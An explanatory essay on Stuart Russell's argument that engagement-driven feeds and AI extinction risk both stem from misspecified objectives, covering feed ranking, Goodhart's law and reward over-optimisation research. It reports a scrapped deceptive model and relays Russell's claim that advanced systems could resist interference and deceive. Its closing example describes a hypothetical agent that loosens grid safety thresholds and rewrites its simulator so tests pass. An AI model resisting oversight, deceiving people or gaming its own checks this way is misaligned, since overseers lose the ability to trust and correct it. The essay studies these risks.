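# Social media feeds and extinction risk as one problem of misspecified objectives

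## What are engagement-driven feeds, and what is a misspecified objective?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or products each user sees. Examples include Facebook's Feed, the YouTube homepage, TikTok's For You page, and the suggestions on Netflix and Amazon. On social media, these systems rank items largely by predicted engagement, which is measured by user activity such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, argues that these feeds already have the design error, a misspecified objective, that could one day cause people to lose control of far more capable machines.

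### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens a social media app, it has far more to show than anyone could read. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) used company blog posts, engineers' papers, leaked documents and press investigations to piece together the usual procedure for choosing what to show. Automated filters remove material that breaks the platform's rules. A fast, rough selection then cuts what may be millions of items to about 500 candidates. A slower model scores each candidate and sorts the list by score, and a last pass adjusts the order so that the user does not see ten posts in a row on one story. Meta's public *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes the same basic process for posts from friends, groups and pages, and also gives a figure of about 500.

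In the scoring step, which matters most here, machine-learning models estimate the probability of each response a user might make to a post. X (formerly Twitter) published code in January 2026 that predicts 15 responses, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). These include liking, replying, reposting and lingering, as well as blocking the author or reporting the post. The models work from past behaviour. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for general readers, they essentially look at how similar users responded to similar posts. By the essay's estimate, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos watched or skipped. Individual predictions are still poor. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended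 posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The predictions are much better in aggregate, across millions of people.

The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × Pr(like) + w₂ × Pr(comment) + w₃ × Pr(share) + … + quality terms

The quality terms push down items such as suspected spam or low-quality news. The ranking also depends heavily on the weights. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a comment 10 and a report to the moderators −50. A holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a comment and a 0.1% chance of a report, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. An angry political post has a 4% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a comment and a 0.2% chance of a report, so it scores 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.24 and ranks above the photo. If an engineer cuts the weight on comments to 2, the photo scores 0.07 and the angry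 post 0, so the photo ranks first even though the user's likely behaviour hasn't changed.

So a feed contains two kinds of target. Engineers train the prediction models to be accurate, and an accurate model is harmless enough by itself. What the feed promotes depends on the weights. Facebook's staff set them by hand for the "meaningful social interactions" formula introduced in 2018, which also boosted posts from people close to the user. Thorburn and colleagues note that other companies let software choose the weights that do best on some larger measure, such as how many users come back. X has not disclosed its weights.

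### From clicks to mixed scores

Until 2012, YouTube's feed roughly maximised clicks, as critics often say feeds do. By YouTube's account, the company noticed in 2011 that a click did not mean a viewer had found what they wanted. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights would click on several promising thumbnails and find only people talking about the match. Engineers added watch time to the ranking, and views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time was also a flawed measure, because people stay up late watching videos they later regret. YouTube began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". It then trained a model to predict the ratings that other viewers would have given.

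Other platforms have moved the same way. Meta describes more than 100 prediction models behind the Facebook Feed, some trained on survey answers about whether a post was "worth your time". In September 2026 Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, went further and named long-term user value as the goal, in an interview covered by PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* (2026). He said that the weight on each signal differs between people and even for one person at different times. Beaupré was describing the company's intentions on a channel it runs, and he gave no supporting data.

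"Maximises clicks" and "maximises engagement" are therefore both simplifications. Thorburn and colleagues, writing on the website of Russell's own research centre, say that no real platform optimises for engagement alone. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which drew on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) concluded that most large platforms still rank primarily by predicted engagement. Five of the seven already used surveys about individual posts. But one platform reported that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers, which makes them a weak signal compared with the vast record of clicks and viewing.

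Platforms funded by advertising have a commercial reason to emphasize engagement. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) points out that when users spend more time on a platform, they see more advertisements and generate more data for targeting the next ones. Feed ranking has a large effect on usage. When researchers moved some users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent over the next three months fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

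Cunningham and colleagues also clear up an ambiguity that causes trouble in arguments about feeds. "The platform maximises X" can refer to any of four levels:

| Level | How the company uses it | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking formula | Scores each post for each user | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |
| Launch decision | Tests a new feature for one or two weeks | Change in clicks, posts seen, quality |
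| Team goal | Compares users with and without new features over 6 to 12 months | Change in daily users, posts seen, quality |
| Company goal | Sets the direction for a team or the whole firm | Daily users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking posts |

A company can reward its managers for one quantity while its ranking formula adds up another. Anyone who says a feed has the wrong objective should be able to say whether the mistake is in the managers' rewards or in the formula.

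### The standard model, the King Midas problem and proxies

In AI, an objective is the quantity that people build or train a system to maximize. Russell (2023) explained in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* that the field long ago adopted a notion of rationality from philosophy and economics, under which a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. People supply the objective, for example by defining checkmate for a chess program or typing a destination into a navigation app, and the machine works out how to achieve it. Russell calls this approach the standard model and notes that control theory, statistics, operations research and economics also use it.

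The plan works in chess because checkmate is all that matters, but driving is harder. In a January 2020 Quanta Magazine article on Russell's ideas, Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford researcher who studies how people and robots interact, said that when people are asked what a self-driving car should do, they answer that it should avoid collisions. But a car with that objective and little else drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh had often sat in San Francisco traffic behind a self-driving car that had stopped to avoid a plastic bag blowing in the wind.

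The car's objective was misspecified because it left out things that the people concerned care about, such as reaching their destination. The car did what its programmers told it to do. Russell calls this kind of harm the King Midas problem, after the king in Greek myth who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got his wish, and found he could no longer eat. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known modern form in 2003, when he imagined a superintelligent robot whose only goal is to make paper clips and which eventually turns the whole world into a paper clip factory. The robot does far more harm than the stalled car, but both result from the same type of mistake in the instructions.

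Designers usually leave things out of an objective because they cannot measure them, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. A car's sensors can detect an object in its path but not whether the journey is a good one. This problem is more acute for feeds. A company may want advertising revenue, contented users and perhaps a healthy public debate, but a ranking formula cannot use these goals directly to choose which post to show one person at a given moment. It can use engagement, because every post gets a response, or no response, within seconds. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay persuasively gives this as the reason engagement is at the core of almost every social media feed.

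How reliable a proxy is depends on the signal it uses. Moehring and colleagues distinguish impulsive actions from deliberate ones, and ambiguous signals from clear ones. A comment may express delight or disgust. A like takes little effort and may not mean much, whereas a survey answer or a deliberately changed setting is better evidence of what the user wants on reflection.

A system is "misaligned" when its goals differ from those of a particular person or group, so the term is incomplete unless we say whose goals we mean. A feed that keeps a teenager watching until two in the morning may be well aligned with the company's revenue targets but badly misaligned with the teenager's goals.

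### Russell's alternative

Russell and other academics founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016, and Russell directs it. CHAI's central proposal is that machines should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do, instead of being given fixed objectives.

CHAI's researchers showed why the uncertainty matters with a small mathematical model, the off-switch game, which Quanta Magazine illustrates with a robot that may book an expensive hotel room for a woman named Harriet. The robot estimates that the booking's value to her is between −40 and +60, with an average of +10, and doing nothing is worth zero. If every value in that range is equally likely, booking at once is worth 10 on average. Letting Harriet approve or block the booking is worth 18, because she blocks it whenever she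 would have disliked the room. A robot built to serve her preferences therefore does better by letting her decide, unless it is already certain what she would choose. The model assumes that Harriet knows what she wants. Russell concedes that real people often act against their own preferences, and that their preferences change. Changing preferences are a particular problem for feeds, because what a feed shows may help change them.

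### Two communities and one claim

Researchers who worry about the effects of AI fall roughly into two communities. AI ethics focuses on present harms and on who holds power over whom, with concerns such as software that discriminates in hiring or lending, surveillance, the treatment of workers, and the dominance of a few companies. AI safety focuses on loss of control and catastrophe, including existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or another disaster from which humanity could never recover. A permanent loss of control to machines would count even if everyone survived. But many people work on both sets of problems, and Russell's Senate testimony covered bias, manipulation by recommender systems, disinformation, and lost jobs as well as extinction.

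People in AI safety and AI ethics have often disagreed about which problems deserve attention, so a claim that connects their concerns would matter to both. It gives people in AI safety a real example with billions of users, where they have otherwise had to rely on thought experiments about paper clips. People in AI ethics get a technical explanation for some of the harms they document, which they can trace to a method the whole industry shares and not just to the carelessness of particular firms. Legislators might also hope to address both dangers with some of the same rules.

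The shared-root claim is that the harms of social media feeds and the risk of extinction from advanced AI both come from machines with misspecified objectives. On this view, feeds differ from the systems that safety researchers fear mainly in capability, so the damage feeds do today is a warning of what the same design would do in a much more powerful machine.

Several things have to be true for that to hold, and each is open to question:

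- Do feeds cause the harms that Russell attributes to them, or do they mostly reflect what users already like and what other people post?
- Can a recommender system score better by changing its users than by serving them, and do real ones do so?
- If a feed earns a company what the company wants, has anybody misspecified anything?
- How much can software that sorts posts reveal about a machine able to make plans of its own and to resist being switched off?
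- Would the remedies for one danger do anything about the other?
- Has the comparison changed the minds of AI ethics researchers who object to talk of extinction?

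## What exactly has Russell claimed, and how has the claim changed?

Russell's argument about feeds combines four claims, and over the years he has made them with very different degrees of confidence:

- Feeds maximise clicks or engagement (the engagement claim).
- They do this partly by learning to change their users, so that the users become more predictable (the manipulation claim).
- As a result, societies have become more polarised (the polarisation claim).
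- More capable systems with wrong objectives could end human control (the loss-of-control claim).

Each claim needs its own evidence. Company documents and published code can largely settle the engagement claim. The manipulation claim concerns what a learning algorithm does to people over months, which is much harder to observe. The polarisation claim also requires those effects to be large enough to matter to whole countries. The loss-of-control claim is a forecast about machines that did not exist when Russell first made it. Someone could consistently accept the engagement and loss-of-control claims while doubting that feeds manipulate or polarise anyone.

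The loss-of-control claim is the oldest. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell recalls first presenting it publicly in November 2013, to a mostly retired audience at an art museum in south London. He told them that superintelligent AI would be the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last, and he compared its arrival to that of a superior alien civilisation. Feeds had become part of the discussion by July 2019, when the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Interview with Stuart Russell* opened with a question about the unintended consequences of recommendation algorithms. The next question was whether misspecified objectives are the same thing as the "value alignment" problem.

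### The passage in *Human Compatible*

Russell's book came out later in 2019, and its first chapter contains the best-known version of the argument. He calls feeds "an inkling of the fire we're playing with". He writes that engineers typically design content-selection algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell says the way to maximise it is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because it is easier to find items that a predictable user will click on. Most people would expect the algorithm to look for items the user already likes instead.

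In an invented example, a new user with broad tastes clicks on five of every thousand posts, because the system has trouble predicting what will appeal to them. After months of increasingly partisan posts, the same person clicks on fifteen of every thousand, nearly all of them attacks on the other party. The platform now gets three times as many clicks per post. To produce this change, the algorithm only has to learn that some sequences of posts lead to more clicks later, which doesn't require understanding politics.

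Predictability alone is not enough, though, because a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable and earns the platform nothing. The user has to become more predictable by becoming more likely to click. Russell connects this to politics when he says that people with more extreme views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. He adds, half joking, that it is hard to imagine which articles would reliably attract die-hard centrists. The link between extreme views and predictability is an intuition, and it is not obviously correct. A model railway enthusiast may be just as predictable as a political extremist, and a system that counts clicks would not favor either.

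The consequences Russell then lists include the resurgence of fascism, the dissolution of the social contract on which democracies rest, and "potentially" the end of the European Union and NATO. He qualifies only the last item. He allows that the code had "a helping hand from some humans", and asks readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do. Two pages later he explains that if people put the wrong objective into a machine more intelligent than they are, it will achieve the objective and they will lose. The "social-media meltdown", he writes, is "just a foretaste of this". This is the original form of the shared-root claim, and in it Russell treats the damage from feeds as an established fact.

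Some sympathetic readers asked what evidence Russell had. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2021, quoted the passage and called it "pretty bold and surprising". The poster did not doubt that a sufficiently sophisticated system would manipulate people this way, but was surprised that Russell thought it was already happening. The poster argued that making people more predictable is difficult, so any gain from it would probably disappear in the noise or be trivial beside the gain from showing people what they already like. The post also distinguished changing what people want from telling them what exists. A viewer who discovers a new YouTube channel becomes more likely to click on its other videos, but the viewer's tastes may not have changed.

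The discussion turned up one lead, a paper on Facebook's experiments with notifications. Facebook's engineers had used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and can learn to accept a smaller reward now for a larger one later. It was unclear whether a system that considered only immediate rewards would have done as well.

Despite these doubts, Penguin's 2023 reissue of *Human Compatible* kept the sentence about fascism, the EU and NATO unchanged, though it added an afterword on developments since 2019.

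### Repetition in 2021, hedging in 2022

Russell made the manipulation claim just as firmly in 2021. *‘Yeah, we’re spooked’* (Davis, 2021), a Guardian interview from that October, reports Russell's view that a machine need not outdo humans at everything to pose a serious risk. "It's something that's unfolding now," Russell said, giving social media as the example. In Davis's paraphrase, the algorithms manipulate and even brainwash users so that their choices become more predictable and bring in more click revenue.

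Soon afterwards he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series of radio talks. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell* (2021), a notice of the opening lecture, describes him as the first computer scientist chosen to give them. Computing's *Social media* quotes him in the lectures repeating, almost word for word, the book's sentence about an algorithm that learns to modify "the user's mind". The New Statesman reported his more striking claim that these algorithms have more power over what people take in than any dictator in history. But that claim is about reach, and a feed can choose much of what a person reads while doing little to change their mind.

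Russell was more careful in *What is AI?*, a World Economic Forum video interview published in June 2022. Asked whether algorithms were destroying society, he first said that "we actually don't know the answer". He explained that the facts are held by the social media companies, which record trillions of clicks, swipes and likes every week and do not let outsiders see them. He then said that the algorithms have learned to manipulate people, "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built".

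That qualification makes the claim considerably weaker. A mathematical model shows what a recommender would do if the real system and its users resembled the model. In 2022, Russell acknowledged that he did not have the data to determine whether they do.

He also blamed people more than he had in the book, where they had only helped the algorithms. He said that a whole industry of clickbait and disinformation had sprung up, and that people had hijacked the algorithms' ability to change users and used it to create the polarisation they wanted. If the 2022 account is right, some of the harm comes from propagandists acting deliberately, and a better objective for the feed would take away one of their tools but not stop them.

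Russell was less cautious a few minutes later in the interview. He said without qualification that social media is changing people's preferences, and described users who had become neo-fascists and were glad of it. He also treated clicks and time spent on a platform as "basically the same thing". The two measures can diverge, as YouTube found when it began to count watch time.

In the book, Russell faults feeds for pursuing clicks, which are the wrong objective. In 2022 he added that a system built to satisfy human preferences, which sounds like the right objective, could go wrong in a similar way, because it could satisfy people's preferences by changing them until people want whatever is on offer. This is awkward for CHAI, which proposes satisfying human preferences as the aim for all machines.

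Russell did not think a ban on changing preferences would work, since reading the Financial Times changes people's preferences too, and most people think education and travel change them for the better. He said moral philosophy has no good answer to whether a machine should serve the person someone is now or the person they will become, which is why he called social media "probably the hardest problem". So a feed is more than a crude early case that a better-chosen objective would fix.

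### Two versions in one Senate document

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, contains both the careful and the bold versions of the argument.

Russell makes the claim more carefully in a list of risks from current AI systems. He states as fact that companies train recommender systems to maximise clicks or engagement, a broader objective than the click-through he describes in the book. He then says that "theoretical analysis and simulations suggest" the systems do this by manipulating users through a long process of behaviour change, rather than by learning to provide suitable content. The only work he cites for this mechanism is a 2022 CHAI simulation paper he co-authored. For polarisation, he relies on "common sense". He reasons that users with more extreme views and tastes are more predictable, so "one would expect" more polarisation,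 even though the algorithms are politically neutral.

The idea is the same as in the book, but Russell now presents it as an intuition. He also calls the argument a hypothesis, and says that nobody can run the large-scale experiments needed to test it, because the companies are secretive and have not dealt with researchers in good faith. Saying that nobody can run them is slightly too strong, given the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram. But the researchers needed Meta's cooperation, so Russell was right that outsiders could not run such tests on their own.

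The bold version comes several pages later, when Russell turns to the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people at every kind of task. He calls the King Midas problem the most obvious way for the standard model to fail, and gives feeds as an early example. He writes that in pursuing clicks or engagement, "they learn to manipulate humans and polarize societies". He now states the hypothesis as fact, though he has offered no new evidence about feeds between the two passages. He then builds on it, arguing that more intelligent systems can prevent human interference, acquire resources and deceive people to pursue the objective they were given.

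In December 2023 Russell sent a shorter document, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), to a Senate forum on AI risk. It repeated the bold sentence unchanged and left out the careful version. Its list of current risks added a reference to personalities, describing feeds that gradually modify people's "preferences and personalities" to make them more predictable consumers of content.

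Russell may not have become more confident in those five months. The December statement mostly condenses his July testimony, and he refers senators to the longer text for details and citations. But a senator who read only the December statement would have thought that researchers had established that the manipulation occurred.

The table compares how strongly he puts each claim.

| Text | Engagement | Manipulation | Polarisation | Loss of control |
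|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Compatible*, 2019 | "Typically" the case | Fact | Fact, though the end of the EU and NATO is only potential | Follows if a machine smarter than people has the wrong objective |
| World Economic Forum, June 2022 | Fact | What the models show; later, fact | Unknown, and partly the work of people who exploit feeds | Possible, with the example of a machine that uses up the oxygen |
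| Testimony, July 2023, on current risks | Fact | Suggested by theory and simulations | Expected on common-sense grounds | Not discussed in this passage |
| Testimony, July 2023, on general-purpose AI | Fact | Fact | Fact | Possible, because smarter systems can resist and deceive |
| Statement, December 2023 | Fact | Fact | Fact | The same, and an "unacceptable risk" at current levels of safety |

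Russell's confidence has varied with context rather than steadily rising or falling. He tends to be careful when feeds are the subject and someone might ask for the evidence, but he is usually bolder when he uses them as an example in arguments about superhuman machines. This is a problem for the shared-root claim, because the example is supposed to give the warning about future machines some support from experience. If the example is itself a prediction from theory, it supports the warning much less.

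In both Senate texts, Russell also complicates the loss-of-control claim by saying that the situation with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is worse than the King Midas problem. Engineers train these models largely to imitate human writing. People write to persuade, sell, win office or find a spouse, and Russell thinks the models may acquire such goals without anyone intending it or being able to tell. In December he said explicitly that the manipulation risk from language models differs from the risk from feeds.

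This is a change from Russell's 2019 position. Engineers chose a feed's objective and can look it up, whereas a language model may have goals that nobody chose. Both could end in disaster, but feeds are a natural example only of the danger from a badly chosen objective. Russell's account had come to include a way of losing control that the comparison with social media does little to explain.

### Regret over the word "alignment"

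By 2026, Russell's warnings about extinction were making headlines of their own. That February, Bove (2026) reported one of them in the Fortune article *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*.

In the autumn OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report published on 7 October about his remarks, Russell said that he had first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it, because it leads people to think that the only solution is to build machines that match us perfectly and know exactly what we want. He considers that goal unattainable, and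 he also thinks it is a mistake to treat alignment as something engineers do once before leaving the machine to run by itself.

Russell used a laboratory robot as an example. If the robot can only roll around the building, its designers can safely tell it to go to the lift or fetch a visitor, because they can foresee nearly everything that might happen. Designers lose that foresight once a system can do many things in the outside world, so any objective they write down is likely to leave out something important.

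Most of this was already in *Human Compatible*, though it may sound like a change of mind. Russell wrote there that machines would inevitably be uncertain about human objectives and that this uncertainty was an advantage. He made the same point in 2022 with the example of a machine that is told to fix the acidity of the oceans and does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen. If its designers rule that out, a side effect may poison the fish, and if they protect the fish, they may have forgotten the seaweed. Russell has dropped a word that suggests an exact and finished match, but he still wants machines that benefit people.

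On Russell's view, even a conscientious company could not write the correct formula for a feed, although the term "misspecified objective" can suggest that it could. YouTube's star ratings and Meta's surveys may make their proxies better, but the formula will still leave out things that users care about, and a powerful enough optimiser could still do harm because of these omissions.

InternetUA's account of the October remarks includes chess, the laboratory robot and King Midas, but not social media. One interview prompted by an OpenAI model is not enough to show that Russell has dropped the comparison.

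Russell has sometimes based his claim on mathematics. getAbstract, a company that summarises books and talks, describes an undated talk in which he argued that a steady supply of slightly more extreme content pushes people towards positions where they are highly predictable. The summary calls this "a mathematical result", because optimising hard for an incomplete objective drives whatever the objective leaves out to extreme values. The phrase may be the summariser's, and it merges a mathematical claim with an empirical one. Mathematics can show what happens to the neglected variables under stated assumptions, but only data from real platforms can show whether feeds have made their users more extreme.

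## Why would optimising an incomplete objective do harm?

The most general mathematical support for Russell's argument comes from his own research centre. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, first presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that under certain conditions a machine with an incomplete objective eventually leaves people far worse off than when it started, whichever incomplete objective its designers chose. They call content recommendation perhaps the clearest demonstration of the problem. But their proof is about designers and machines in general, and it applies to feeds only if feeds meet its conditions.

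### The model and the theorem

The model has a "human", who stands for any designer, and a "robot", which stands for any AI system. It has four parts:

1. The world has L attributes that the human values. True value, U, rises whenever any one of them rises.
2. Resources are limited. Only some combinations of attributes are possible, and more of any attribute uses up some of what is available.
3. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
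4. The human gives the robot a proxy objective that covers only J of the L attributes, where J is less than L. The robot changes the world bit by bit and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

If the process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on something the proxy includes, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled. This seems to be the result described in getAbstract's summary of Russell's talk. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that it may do no harm, since the floor might be tolerable.

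The main theorem therefore adds two conditions. First, for any level of true value, the possible states that reach that level must form a compact set, which here means roughly that a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. Under these conditions, for any level of true value, however bad, a sufficiently low floor guarantees that the robot ends up at or below that level. This holds regardless of the starting point, the robot's method or the choice of attributes for the proxy. The compactness condition is also necessary. Where it fails, there is a proxy that the robot can maximise while true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

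Diminishing returns are the most natural reason for the condition to hold. An attribute's sensitivity here means the gain in true value per unit of resources spent on it. If every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as people get more of that attribute, the theorem applies, given some technical assumptions.

### A worked example

Suppose a feed has 100 units of some resource, such as the user's time, to divide between engagement, x, and wellbeing, y. The true value is √x + √y, so both have diminishing returns. The feed is rewarded only for x and starts at x = 20.

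| Engagement x | Wellbeing y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 96 | 4 | 11.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first because engagement is scarce. At x = 20, another unit of engagement adds about 0.11 to true value and takes away about 0.06 through lost wellbeing. At x = 50 the two are equal, and after that every unit does net harm. The user is no worse off than at the start until engagement passes 80, four times its starting level. True value then falls quickly from 13.4 to 10, with more than half of that fall in the last four units.

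If a company tested this feed at x = 30 and x = 40, it would find that engagement and true value both rose. It would have good evidence that the change from 30 to 40 was an improvement, but no evidence about what happens at 90. When platforms test new features for one or two weeks, they also compare nearby points.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content, and the wellbeing of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The feed starts with a chronological or random ranking, which gives high diversity and wellbeing. Its designers then reward only revenue and engagement quality, partly because wellbeing is extremely hard to measure. True value rises, levels off and then drops steeply. They tested every pair of attributes as the proxy, and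 each pair eventually did harm, so in this model the designers could not avoid harm by choosing a different pair.

But the harm in that illustration is limited. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each attribute. If the proxy weights its two attributes equally, the feed ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. Pushing wellbeing below zero would not raise the proxy further, because under a limit on squares a negative amount uses as much of the budget as a positive one. This symmetry breaks the model's rule that more of an attribute always uses more of the budget, so the example shows over-optimisation without the unlimited losses of the theorem.

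### How much depends on the assumptions?

Competition for resources explains much of the harm. If engineers make videos load faster, people may watch more and be happier, in which case rewarding watch time does no harm. The model allows for this while there are spare resources, but these eventually run out. That seems realistic for a user's time, since an hour spent scrolling can't be spent asleep. It is less obvious that a feed must give up accuracy to earn more from advertising.

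Competition alone is not enough either, because harm also requires that people want a balance. If true value in the worked example were x + y, it would stay at 100 however the system divided the units.

The size of the loss depends on how low true value can fall. With square roots, a user with no wellbeing still has a true value of 10. If we replace √y with the logarithm of y, which might suit something people cannot do without, such as Midas's food, true value falls without limit as y approaches zero. We can't tell from the theorem which function fits a feed. A user can limit some of the damage to their own life by closing the app, but they can't opt out of what the feed does to their neighbours' politics.

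The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes and that nobody stops the robot. Companies revise their ranking formulas, as YouTube did when it moved beyond clicks, so the proof does not strictly apply to real feeds. It still gives a good reason to distrust a fixed engagement target, but no estimate of how much harm the target has done or will do.

### Goodhart's law and its milder forms

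The theorem is one way to make Goodhart's law precise. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the familiar version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Researchers use the term "over-optimisation" for pushing a proxy past the point where true value peaks.

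Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study proxies that leave things out. Other researchers treat a proxy as the true goal plus an error, and study what happens when someone selects only the highest-scoring options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. A very high score is still a sign of quality if extreme errors are very rare, as in a normal distribution, but if they are common enough, the top scores come mostly from errors and choosing more strictly makes the outcome worse. In such cases, by their rough rule, even a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal is safe only for picking the top 49% of options, and picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

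El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommender whose designers underestimated how far its content would shift the user's tastes. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy correlated at 0.8 with true satisfaction. The algorithm with the best proxy score achieved a true score of 986, although a true score of 56,539 was available. They call this result suggestive, but not compelling evidence about what happens in practice.

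How much harm is done depends on whether the errors in the objective are related to the true goal. When they are independent of it, selecting harder can eliminate the gains, but on average the result is no worse than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang could produce unlimited losses only by making extreme errors most common where the true outcome was worst. Clickbait is at least a mild case of this, because a misleading thumbnail scores well by promising something the video does not deliver.

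In some conditions over-optimisation does little harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes a "benign" case in which the proxy becomes almost useless for telling the top options apart, yet the goal keeps rising. If the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, and the goal has four times the variance, each extra point of proxy score still adds about 0.8 points of real value. Errors can even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that scoring mediocre answers too low can speed up a language model's training, because the model is less likely to get stuck on them.

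Most of the experimental evidence comes from language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on those predictions. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that true value can keep rising without limit if the reward model's errors are independent of true value and extreme errors are rare. The scores of two public reward models looked consistent with extreme errors being rare. But earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues had still found over-optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues think this was probably because the errors were not independent of true value.

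Gao's team found that true reward at first rises roughly with the square root of the distance training has moved the model from its starting point, then stalls or falls. To test how much additional data would help, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treated a large model's judgments as the true reward and trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. More comparisons raised the peak true reward, but slowly. In their theory, the distance a model can safely move grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the distance that 1,000 comparisons allow would take roughly a million.

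Where a proxy's errors fall matters as well as how many there are. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) found that over-optimisation came mainly from mistakes in scoring the best answers. Checking a proxy on typical cases can miss these mistakes, because an optimiser mostly selects exceptional cases.

### Limits on impact and regular updates

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to stop the robot from affecting anything its objective omits. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed. But if all 100 units in the worked example are in use and wellbeing must stay at 80, engagement must stay at 20 and the system can do nothing useful. They also concede that it is hard to tell a machine to leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed.

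A rougher approach is to limit how far the system moves from its starting behaviour. This can fail if the proxy has a serious error near that behaviour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) includes a five-output calculation in which one proxy overrated an output that was already common. A limited adjustment was enough to cut true reward from 0.31 to 0.04. With a different proxy, whose errors were on rare outputs, unrestricted optimisation raised true reward to 0.67 before it fell to 0.40, still higher than at the start.

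The other remedy is to keep changing the objective. At regular intervals, the human checks the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. This guarantees nothing if the robot might destroy a great deal of wellbeing for a tiny gain in engagement, so the remedy relies on the assumption that the robot is efficient and gives things up only to get more of what its proxy counts. The human should then reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment. As long as the robot moves slowly enough for people to react, true value rises at each step. In the worked example, this means rewarding engagement until x = 50 and then stopping. Combining updates with strict limits on impact leads to the best possible state.

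Correcting a feed's objective is hard mainly because the human has to see the state of every attribute. Designers left community wellbeing out of the objective because they could not measure it, and they will have the same trouble when they decide whether the objective needs changing. The human must also remain able to change the objective, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the robot must not hinder this.

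Experiments suggest that refreshing the reward model and stopping training early both help, but with limits. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), refreshing the reward model each round reduced over-optimisation in simulations, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a rule for stopping training early prevented over-optimisation in every test, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

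Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the case for restraint to very capable agents. They imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. Engineers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but there are too many possible tricks to list. Under the paper's conditions, a fixed objective is safe for a sufficiently capable agent only if it contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The basic proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, a strong assumption that the paper relaxes only partly.

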